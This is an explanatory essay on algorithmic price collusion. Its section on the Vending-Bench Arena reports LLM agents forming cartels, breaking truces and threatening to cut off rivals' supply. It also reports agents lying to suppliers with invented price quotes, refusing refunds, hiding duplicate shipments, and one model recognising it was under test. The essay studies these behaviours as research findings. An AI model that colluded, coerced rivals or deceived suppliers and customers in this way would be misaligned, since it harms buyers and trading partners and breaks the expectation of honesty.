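The threat is effective because the fast shop responds before the slow shop can benefit from a price cut. Carrying out the threat costs the fast shop nothing, unlike the bad review that cost the bicycle seller 2 dollars, because the price it switches to is the one that then earns it the most. The fast shop needs commitment to hold to its promise to keep its own price up if its rival does. Once the rival charges 2.15, the fast shop could drop to 1.38 and earn about 1,435 dollars instead of 1,210. If it kept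 doing that, the rival would have no reason to keep its price up. Using software that nobody reprograms for weeks prevents the fast shop from making that cut.

The fast shop needs neither an instant response nor full commitment to push prices up. With full commitment, it earns more than its share of the cartel's profit once its response is in effect for about half the time between its rival's price changes. Adding slow rivals weakens the effect only gradually, and with ten of them prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

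The slow shop doesn't have to know that the rule exists. Brown and MacKay also simulate a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction has been paying better. The fast shop uses a simpler rule, which keeps its price at a fixed fraction of the rival's. Each price cut therefore earns the slow shop less, and each increase earns it more, than it would if the fast shop's price stayed the same. When the fast shop responds instantly, the slow shop's price settles at 1.73 dollars. In a simulation with a somewhat slower response, prices settled after about 20 rounds.

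### High prices when neither seller punishes

This rule still punishes a price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even when neither seller's strategy contains a punishment. In the paper's model, two sellers with no costs compete for a customer who will pay up to 100 dollars and buys from whoever is cheaper. Ordinary competition would drive the price to almost zero.

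The first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, a common kind of learning rule that in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned. The second seller ignores the first seller's price and picks its own at random each day, with every price from 0 to 100 dollars always equally likely. If the first seller charges 50, it makes the sale on half the days and earns 25 dollars a day on average. Any other price earns it less, so it settles at 50. The second seller makes the sale on the other days, at an average price of 25, and so earns 12.50 a day. The customer pays 37.50 on average.

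The second seller can choose better odds for its random price. If the chance that its price exceeds x dollars is 37/x for every x between 37 and 100, the learner earns about 37 dollars a day at any price in that range. A small change to the odds then makes the learner favour prices near 100 dollars. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated numerically that the average price would be about 74 dollars and that each seller would earn about 37.

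The second seller has reason not to undercut the learner. Charging slightly less would win it every sale at first, but the learner would then lower its price too, and both would end up earning almost nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, for learning rules that meet a stricter version of the no-regret condition, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm.

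The learner cuts its price only because a lower price has become more profitable, as any competing shop would, although this deters undercutting in much the same way as a threat. The result also depends on the second seller not following its rival's prices. When both sellers use standard learning rules of this kind, prices fall to the competitive level.

### What a regulator could look for

A ban on algorithms that reward and punish rivals would miss the learner and the random seller, because an inspector would find no such system in their code. Regulators might try this ban because many economists define collusion by its system of rewards and punishments. The fast shop would be nearly as hard to catch, because it answers a price cut with the same cut an honest competitor would make. The suspicious part of its rule is the high price it returns to when the rival complies.

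*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing results instead. The audit checks whether a seller could have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price, with its rival's prices unchanged. Two sellers cannot both pass while prices stay high. The random seller in the first example fails because it earned 12.50 a day and could have earned 49 by always charging 49.

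However, the audit treats the rival's prices as fixed, so it also flags a seller that holds back because it correctly expects retaliation. It would flag the slow shop as well as the fast one, because the slow shop could seemingly have earned 1,290 dollars instead of 760 against a price of 1.93. The audit effectively requires sellers to ignore how rivals will react, which is much stricter than banning threats.

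Another approach is to limit the speed advantage. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that competition law cannot deal with harm that arises without collusion, and propose rules on when and how firms may set prices. If both shops could change prices only at the same moments, neither would charge more than 1.14 in the example above. A marketplace could impose such a rule on its sellers, much as an exchange can hold batch auctions. But Brown and MacKay find that a marketplace concerned mainly with its sellers' profits does better by letting some of them react faster.

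### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Many stations adopted software from a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024). No public record shows which stations used such software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing had shifted abruptly, for example in how often they changed their prices. Most of these shifts happened around the time the software spread.

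A station that expected its margins to rise might have been more likely to buy the software, which would make the software look more effective than it was. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

Margins rose only at stations with a local competitor. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without a competitor should have gained too. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors put the average increase at 9%. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would be a little over 2 cents.

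The finding about single adopters is evidence against coercion as the explanation. In Brown and MacKay's model, one fast station should have been enough to raise both stations' prices. But the adopters may not have been much faster than their neighbours, or their software may not have exploited their speed. Other evidence from petrol retailing supports the model. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and colleagues of a retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer observe and respond to its rivals' prices quickly. Byrne and colleagues concluded that differences in pricing speed raise prices.

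### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines from five large online retailers for *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. Some retailers changed prices once a week and others several times an hour, and the faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that responded to slower rivals. One software vendor sells a basic plan that updates prices hourly and a premium plan that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. Against a rival on the basic plan, a premium customer would have its response in place for 97.5% of each hour. In the two-shop example, about 80% is enough to push the slow shop's price above the cartel price, if the fast shop is fully committed to its rule.

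Brown and MacKay also cite some evidence of commitment, from Musolff's research on Amazon sellers whose pricing rules undercut a rival and then reset to a higher price. Online retail therefore has both the speed differences and the commitment that coercion requires, but nobody has yet shown that a particular retailer's rule made its rivals raise their prices. The faster firm always gains in the model, so sellers also have a reason to start an arms race for speed like the one in share trading.

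### Language models that avoid price wars

Someone had to design the pricing rules discussed so far or choose a method for learning them, whereas an LLM agent needs only an instruction in ordinary language. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell them that the competitor was a machine. Each product cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92.

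The researchers tested two prompts in 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also warned against "actions which undermine profitability", while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second and were substantially higher with the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first prompt also said that a lower price would sell more, so the second prompt's statement about sales was not new information.

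Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the agents' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore raise prices, though the measured effect is small by itself.

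The agents also retaliated, but mildly. With the first prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, and about 2 cents in the long run. That seems too little to deter price cuts. Under the study's demand formula, an agent that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60 would raise its profit from about 34 to about 38 per round, even after such a response. These responses are averages, so the agents may have reacted more harshly to large cuts. If they did not, they kept prices high partly because they expected a price war that their rival would not have fought.

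The result also holds for a newer model. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, prices averaged 1.79. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which LLM firms that sold several goods softened competition in a different way, by dividing the markets between them, again without communicating.

### Do high prices survive when sellers differ?

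In most of these runs, the two agents shared a model and instructions, which makes it easier to settle on a common price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and some competed against sellers using Q-learning, an older method that learns prices by trial and error. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long period.

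| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| Two LLM agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
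| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers cut the price increase by half or more, and having five sellers nearly eliminated it. A difference in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. So prices may still be high when shops buy models of different sizes, especially if only two or three shops compete.

The two teams gave their agents different instructions about patience, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two short-sighted agents priced competitively. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly moved, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. An agent that prefers earlier profits still has a reason to worry about a price war, unlike one that cares only about the present.

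Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also object that the result depends on how a firm connects the model to the market. They used a harsher market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. LLM agents that set a price every round after reading the full price history still kept prices high. But when the agents saw only a summary of past results and chose the odds of charging each price over the next 25 rounds, two of them drove prices down towards cost. Calling a model less often costs less, so some firms may choose this more competitive set-up for that reason alone.

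Mixing the two set-ups produced a result closer to Brown and MacKay's unequal pair. An agent that saw the full history set a high price, and an agent that saw a summary but updated every round learned to sell just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win sales, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost without stabilising, so an inspector who looked only for stable, matching prices might miss the pattern. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

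A merchant who wants to avoid collusion cannot rely on asking the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, although agents running on GPT-4 had already kept prices high in their experiment. Telling the agent not to collude may work better, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded when the prompt told them to avoid collusion. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that an auditor should also check what data the agent receives and how often it sets prices. The agents in all these studies could influence each other only through prices, whereas those in Vending-Bench Arena could also agree on prices by email.

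## Vending-Bench Arena: price wars, broken truces and supply threats

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which LLM agents run rival vending machines at one location for a year. Like the pricing algorithms, they watch each other's prices, but they can also email one another, trade goods and send each other money. An agent can propose a price agreement in plain words, threaten a rival that undercuts it, or secretly break an agreement. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, tested a series of new models in the Arena in 2026. Its reports describe more threats and broken agreements than any of the experiments above.

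### Running a machine next to a rival's

The Arena builds on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a single agent runs a vending machine for a year. The agent starts with 500 dollars and pays 2 dollars a day for its spot. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, its business closes. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, and reliable ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent knows from its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

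In the Arena, several agents run vending businesses side by side, and each is scored separately. They write to one another under pseudonyms that don't reveal which model is behind each name. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so an agent that charges a cent less than its neighbours can take most of their sales.

The Arena's prompt also warns that less profitable agents will be shut down. An agent that takes this seriously has to consider its rivals' balances as well as its own. Suppose a price war would cost it $100 and its closest rival $200. An agent maximising only its own balance would avoid the war, but one that expects to be shut down for finishing behind has a reason to start it. The warning makes threats of mutual harm more credible, because carrying them out can improve the threatener's rank.

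Agents can complain to management about one another, but in the July games this achieved nothing. Every complaint got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

### February to April: price floors and a captive customer

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised price floors, agreements among the agents not to sell below a certain price. Futurism reported that the model had formed a cartel, a group of sellers that fix prices together. When one rival ran desperately short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at a markup. This was hard bargaining rather than a threat, because Opus 4.6 only took advantage of the rival's poor alternatives.

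An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview went further in April. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supply to dictate the competitor's prices, according to section 4.2.4 of the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its tests).

An invented example shows why the dependence matters. Suppose a rival buys drinks at 1.50 dollars and sells 20 a day at 2.00, earning 10 dollars a day. Another agent offers it the same drinks at 1.35 dollars, so the rival drops its old supplier and earns 13 dollars a day. With 100 days left in the year, the agent threatens to stop deliveries unless it can control the rival's prices. If the rival refuses, and earns nothing for the 20 days it needs to find a new supplier at 1.50 dollars, it will make 10 dollars a day for the remaining 80 days, or 800 dollars. It is better off obeying any order that leaves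 it more than 8 dollars a day, even though it earned 10 before it took the discount.

Cutting off a rival's supply can be profitable for a while, unlike the bicycle seller's bad review. A wholesaler that also runs the neighbouring machine gains some of the customers who find the rival's machine empty. It loses the wholesale business once the rival finds another supplier, so the threat is most believable near the end of the year, when little of that business is left to lose.

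Whether a long-standing supplier's threat to stop deliveries counts as coercion can depend on the baseline it is judged against. "Coercion" is the natural word in the Mythos Preview case because the agent had made its rival dependent on it and made the threat in order to control the rival's prices.

### May and June: threats to keep a cartel together

Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May and found no run in which it lied to suppliers or used its stock as leverage. It still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it accepted an invitation to collude, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". A 34% rise on a drink that costs $1.50 and sells for $1.75 brings the price to about $2.35 and increases the margin from 25 cents to about 85.

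When a rival sold below the agreed price, Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war. In one email it wrote that it and a third agent had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival "would bleed out first". It offered to hold its own prices if the rival restored the old ones. This closely follows Schelling's pattern, because the threat comes with a promise that gives the rival a reason to comply.

Bankruptcy is less of a danger than the threat implies. An agent that sells at cost loses only the $2 daily fee, so one with $500 could stay open for 250 days. The rival's real loss would be its profit, and the agents threatening it would lose theirs too. Their larger reserves would matter only if they were willing to sell well below cost or cared more about finishing ahead than about the money.

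Opus 4.8 did not always agree to collude. It turned down one proposal because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules", and before accepting another it considered whether somebody might report it. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that gave ethical reasons for refusing. An agent that holds back because it fears penalties is likely to show less restraint when it expects none.

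Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in these runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to sell wholesale to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", much as Mythos Preview had done.

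Five runs are few, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still appear in about one in ten such comparisons. The result is consistent with the Arena runs but is weak evidence on its own. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs found that this explains only part of the gap, because after adjusting for total emails, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

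Early in one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, while rivals were undercutting it by pennies, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An operator who tested the agent beforehand by asking it about price-fixing would have received the right answer, even though the model did not hold to the rule once margins got thin. Fish and colleagues ran into the same problem with GPT-4.

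### July: a truce at 2.15 dollars

The clearest truce comes from July, when Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Sol promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

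Each bottle makes a profit of 65 cents at 2.15 dollars and 64 cents at 2.14. To see what the one-cent cut was worth, suppose customers buy 60 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between machines when prices are equal. In the table, the floor, the cost and Sol's price come from the simulation, and the other figures are a worked example. The profits are before the 2-dollar fee is subtracted.

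| Stage | Sol's price | Rivals' price | Sol's profit per day | Each rival's profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the truce | 2.15 | 2.15 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| Sol breaks it | 2.14 | 2.15 | 38.40 | 0 |
| The rivals answer | 2.14 | 2.13 | 0 | 18.90 |
| Price war | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Profit just covers the fee | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On the day of the breach, Sol earns 25.40 dollars more than it would have under the truce. If its rivals drop their prices straight to 1.65 dollars and stay there, Sol earns 10 dollars a day less than under the truce, so it has lost the whole gain by the third day. If the three instead undercut one another by a cent a day and take turns being cheapest, the price falls so slowly that the gain lasts about two weeks. In a game that runs for a year, breaking a truce is profitable only if the rivals are slow to notice, respond mildly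 or quickly make peace again, or if the game is so close to its end that there is no time left for a price war.

The gain from undercutting also depends on stock. If Sol had only enough bottles for the couple of days it had mentioned, charging a cent less would have sold them faster but increased its profit only if it could refill the machine sooner.

The truce costs customers 30 dollars a day compared with a price war at 1.65, so they benefit when Sol breaks it. The number of broken truces is therefore not a measure of harm. Proposing and agreeing to a truce is what harms customers, although Sol's rivals suffer when it is broken. More trustworthy agents might have kept the price at 2.15 all year.

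### Eleven broken truces

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1, according to Andon Labs' count for all the July games. Opus 5 also proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, so it had more agreements to break. The counts cannot show which of the three was least likely to keep a truce without the number of truces each agent entered.

The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention this for a week, while both of the other agents undercut Kimi K3. In the example above, an agent that held to 2.15 for a week while the others sold for less would lose about 91 dollars of profit. An agent that broke a truce unnoticed for a week would gain about 178 dollars, and 18 days of price war would erase that gain. Most of the gain therefore comes after the first day, while the breach is still unnoticed. An agent that joins a truce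 has good reason to check its rivals' posted prices every day and ignore what the rivals write about their prices.

Opus 5 also began selling wholesale without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This was an inducement rather than a threat, because a rival that declined would go on buying elsewhere, but the effect is the same as a cartel's. If a rival saves 15 cents a bottle and agrees to charge $2.15, its customers pay more, it earns more, and its supplier no longer has to worry about being undercut. Once the rival depends on the discount, the wholesaler can make the same threat that Mythos Preview made in April.

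At one point Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Andon Labs found that it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, including proposals to divide products between the agents. If one agent sells only water and another only soda, neither has a competitor for its product, so both can charge more without agreeing on prices.

### September: no cartels, but invented quotes

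In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 played four Arena games and did not collude. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But all three deceived their suppliers.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context or the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

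One example from Opus 5.5 meets the second condition. Opus 5.5 had been paying a distributor roughly 1.2 times its estimate of a benchmark price, and it wanted to pay a new supplier about 0.95 times that benchmark. It multiplied its real prices by about 0.79, which is 0.95 divided by 1.2, and presented the results as what the old distributor had charged. For example, it listed a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about 1.20 dollars at 0.95. It also claimed to have done business with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks.

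In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying 1.35 dollars per soda, and its supplier refused its request for a lower price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying 1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. On 20 sodas a day, the lie would save 7 dollars a day. Similarly, Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged 2.55 dollars to match 2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that its wholesaler already charged 2.45.

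A supplier could have stopped these lies by asking to see an invoice. As with the proof in Xie's model, an invoice would settle the dispute, and an honest buyer could easily provide one. A human supplier might also have been more suspicious of a stranger's list of unusually low prices, so the invented quotes may have succeeded partly because the simulated suppliers were too trusting, and not only because of what the buyers did.

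GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers, refused most refunds, and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. Deception written down as policy is more likely to recur than an improvised lie, because the agent will read the policy every time the situation comes up.

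Between July and September, one kind of misconduct disappeared in the newest models, while another spread to a model family that had not shown it before. A company that had tested its agent only for price-fixing would have missed the change.

### November: a model that recognised the test

Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-agent test when it took it in November. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model recalled Andon Labs' paper and knew from it that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed price sensitivity. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable 5.2 suspected a trap. It took customers' complaints for test questions and doubted that its trading partners were real.

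Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs' public description mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands. But the suspicions did not help it make money. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, finished with $16,484. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of this result, and its poor memory was another problem.

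### Did the misconduct pay?

Opus 5 came second in the July Arena games, although press coverage suggested that breaking truces and lying to suppliers had won it the game. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both gave 11,182 dollars as what it earned in competition with other agents. Andon Labs lists that figure (11,181.87 dollars) on its leaderboard for agents that run a machine alone.

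| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619 | about 7,400 | −23% | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 11,182 | about 7,000 | −37% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | | about 3,200 | | 1 |
| **September** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | 10,530 | −27% | no collusion |
| Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | 8,094 | −12% | no collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | 7,930 | −25% | no collusion |

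TechFeed reported the July balances for the Arena, and Andon Labs reported the September ones. In July, the agent that broke the most truces had the largest drop from its solo earnings, and it lost to an agent it had beaten on the solo leaderboard. In June, Fable 5 proposed all the cartels and finished last of three. Neither result suggests that scheming helped agents win.

The July results do not prove that dishonesty was a losing strategy either. Sol and Opus 5 finished about 400 dollars apart over six games. Andon Labs puts a margin of 1,338 dollars on Sol's solo average and 2,094 on Opus 5's, so that gap could easily be luck. Sol, the July winner, had also acted dishonestly by proposing the truce at 2.15 and then breaking it. And an agent's balance reflects everything it does over a year, so a good price for soda can make up for a stupid email.

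Collusion does not seem to have made the group richer. The three September agents formed no cartels and earned 26,554 dollars between them, while the three July agents formed cartels and earned about 17,600. The September models were more capable, but they also earned more relative to their solo results. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 together earned 78% of what they had earned alone, while July's GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 together earned 69%. A cartel that held for a whole year should have raised everyone's profits, but the July cartels kept breaking down, which is a likely reason they did not. The difference could also come from how the particular models compete.

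Refunds were too small to decide who won. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers only 8.54 dollars across the six July games, or about 1.40 a game, while Sol paid 655 dollars, or about 109 a game. Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 at most an estimated 424 dollars a run, about 6% of its balance. If it had paid out the full 424 dollars each time, it would have ended with roughly 6,600 dollars and still come second. Sol would have gained about 1.5% by paying nothing. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing effort because there was no clear penalty, and it was right about the penalty.

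Lying to suppliers is the only practice that visibly earned money, because the supplier that matched the invented price of 1.00 dollar had no other stated reason to go so low. But agents could succeed without it. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the best solo score in September, at 15,515 dollars, and Andon Labs had cited the earlier GPT models as its example of agents that score well without misconduct. Among the September models, Opus 5.5 had the most elaborate invented price list and the lowest solo score. Better sourcing and steady work through the year seem to matter more than any trick.

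### How far the simulation can be trusted

The most obvious weakness is the small number of games, with five in June, six in July and four in September. Even if cartels formed in half of all games between the September models, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in four games. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion roughly thirty times, which makes a real change more likely, at least for that model. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 may have been just as unwilling to collude, or they may have met too few partners who wanted to.

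The prompt could also explain the price wars and the supply threats, which are about relative position. Agents are told that the less profitable among them will be shut down, which gives them a motive to do whatever works, and few companies would write such an instruction. The prompt explains much less about the invented quotes, because the examples that Andon Labs gives from Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 come from solo runs, in which the agent had no rivals. An ordinary instruction to maximise profit was evidently enough to produce those quotes.

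Explicitly forbidding such conduct may also be a simple remedy. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI agents that manage other agents, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested. Adding a ban on price agreements and false quotes to the Arena's instructions would show whether the same holds between competitors. Until someone runs that test, the Arena is better evidence of what agents do when their instructions don't address such conduct than of what they would do in a carefully managed business.

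The agents' awareness of the simulation is harder to deal with, because it could bias the results in either direction. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because it thought the customers were only part of the simulation, so a model that treats the Arena as a game may behave worse there than it would towards real people, while one that suspects it is being tested may behave better. Fable 5.2's distrust shows how strongly such a suspicion can change an agent's behaviour, and it might also partly explain the September models' refusal to collude.

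Petersson of Andon Labs does not find this argument reassuring. People can tell a video game from real life, he points out, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. An agent that wrongly concludes that its real customers are simulated would have the same excuse as Fable 5. TechFeed reports his remark alongside Anthropic's own tests, published five days before Andon Labs' July results, in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. Both sets of results can be true, because a model may rarely deceive across a wide range of standard tests but do so regularly when it has a year to make money and a supplier who can't check its claims.

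The last objection is that the Arena, unlike most real markets, has no enforcement. No court, regulator or platform punishes a cartel or a false quote, and the complaints desk does not respond. In the worked example, a truce at 2.15 dollars earns each agent 10 dollars a day more than a price war, or 1,000 dollars over 100 days. If inspectors caught one cartel in four, a fine above 4,000 dollars would make the truce unprofitable on average, and that is more than Kimi K3's balance in July.

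The agents' reasoning suggests that penalties would work on some of them. Opus 4.8 turned down collusion when it expected trouble, and Opus 5 ignored refunds because it expected none. But a fine only deters an agent that expects it to be enforced. After the first few automatic replies, an agent in the Arena had good evidence that complaints had no effect, and agents would learn the same in any marketplace that handled complaints this way.

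## Surrogate goals: making threats against an agent less harmful

A firm that sends its agent into a marketplace without working penalties cannot stop other agents from threatening it, but it may be able to reduce the damage when they carry out a threat. One proposal is to give the firm's agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that makes it treat a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. The name comes from Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

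### Burning money instead of buying adverts

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate the idea with two rival businesses. Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose the adverts would cost Bob 400 dollars, the market is worth 300 dollars to him, and Alice gains 200 if he goes. She always runs the adverts when he refuses, but Bob's agent can't be sure of that, and it gives in 70% of the time. Bob's expected loss is

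0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 400 = 330 dollars

Bob now tells his agent to treat Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending 100 dollars on adverts. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead of buying adverts, and the agent still gives in 70% of the time. When it refuses, she burns her 100 dollars and Bob loses nothing.

| | Alice threatens adverts | Alice threatens to burn money |
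|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss if his agent gives in (70%) | 300 | 300 |
| Bob's loss if his agent refuses (30%) | 400 | 0 |
| Bob's expected loss | 330 | 210 |
| Alice's expected gain | 110 | 110 |

Bob saves 120 dollars on average and Alice is no worse off. He still loses the remaining 210 dollars by giving in, and a surrogate goal does not reduce that loss. Baumann says that the target may still hand over resources, and that the aim is only to prevent the worst outcome, in which the threatener does the harm.

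The surrogate can be something other than burned money. In Baumann's example, the agent wants nobody to make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres practically never exist, so the goal should not affect the agent's behaviour until somebody makes a threat. Baumann also tentatively suggests that people's strong reactions to flag burning work a little like a surrogate goal, since burning a flag does not damage the country itself.

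### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call such a change safe if it is certain to leave nobody worse off, however the agents would have played. Bob's surrogate goal saves him 400 dollars times the chance that his agent refuses. He saves 40 dollars if the agent gives in 90% of the time and 360 dollars if it gives in 10% of the time, and he doesn't need to know which figure is right. If he instead offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much her threats were likely to cost him, and she would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

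Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example has two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each sends a delegate who either demands the desert with an army or holds back. If both demand it, they fight a war and each country gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both hold back, each gets 1. The governments cannot predict what their delegates will do, but they can agree to send the delegates without armies and reward them as if two unarmed demands led to war. The delegates then face the same choice with the same rewards, but if both demand the desert, nobody fights and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

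In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate makes the demand a quarter of the time, so they clash in one game out of 16 on average. Replacing −3 with 1 in those games raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The agreement would also help at any other rate of clashes. It has to be conditional, because a country that disarmed alone would lose the desert to the other's army.

A harmless version of a conflict, like the one the countries had, doesn't always exist. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that binding payments can help when there isn't one. In its version of the game of Chicken, two players who both dare get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. A player can also concede completely, but this gives the rival 8 and the conceding player nothing, so nobody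 would normally choose it. With payments, the player who would have swerved can concede completely and receive 3 back, which changes the payoffs from 5 and 1 to 5 and 3. When both dare, a lottery makes them collide with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, which raises each player's payoff from −9 to −2 on average. Both players do at least as well in every case, and the gaps between outcomes all shrink by half, so the best way to play stays the same. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more common.

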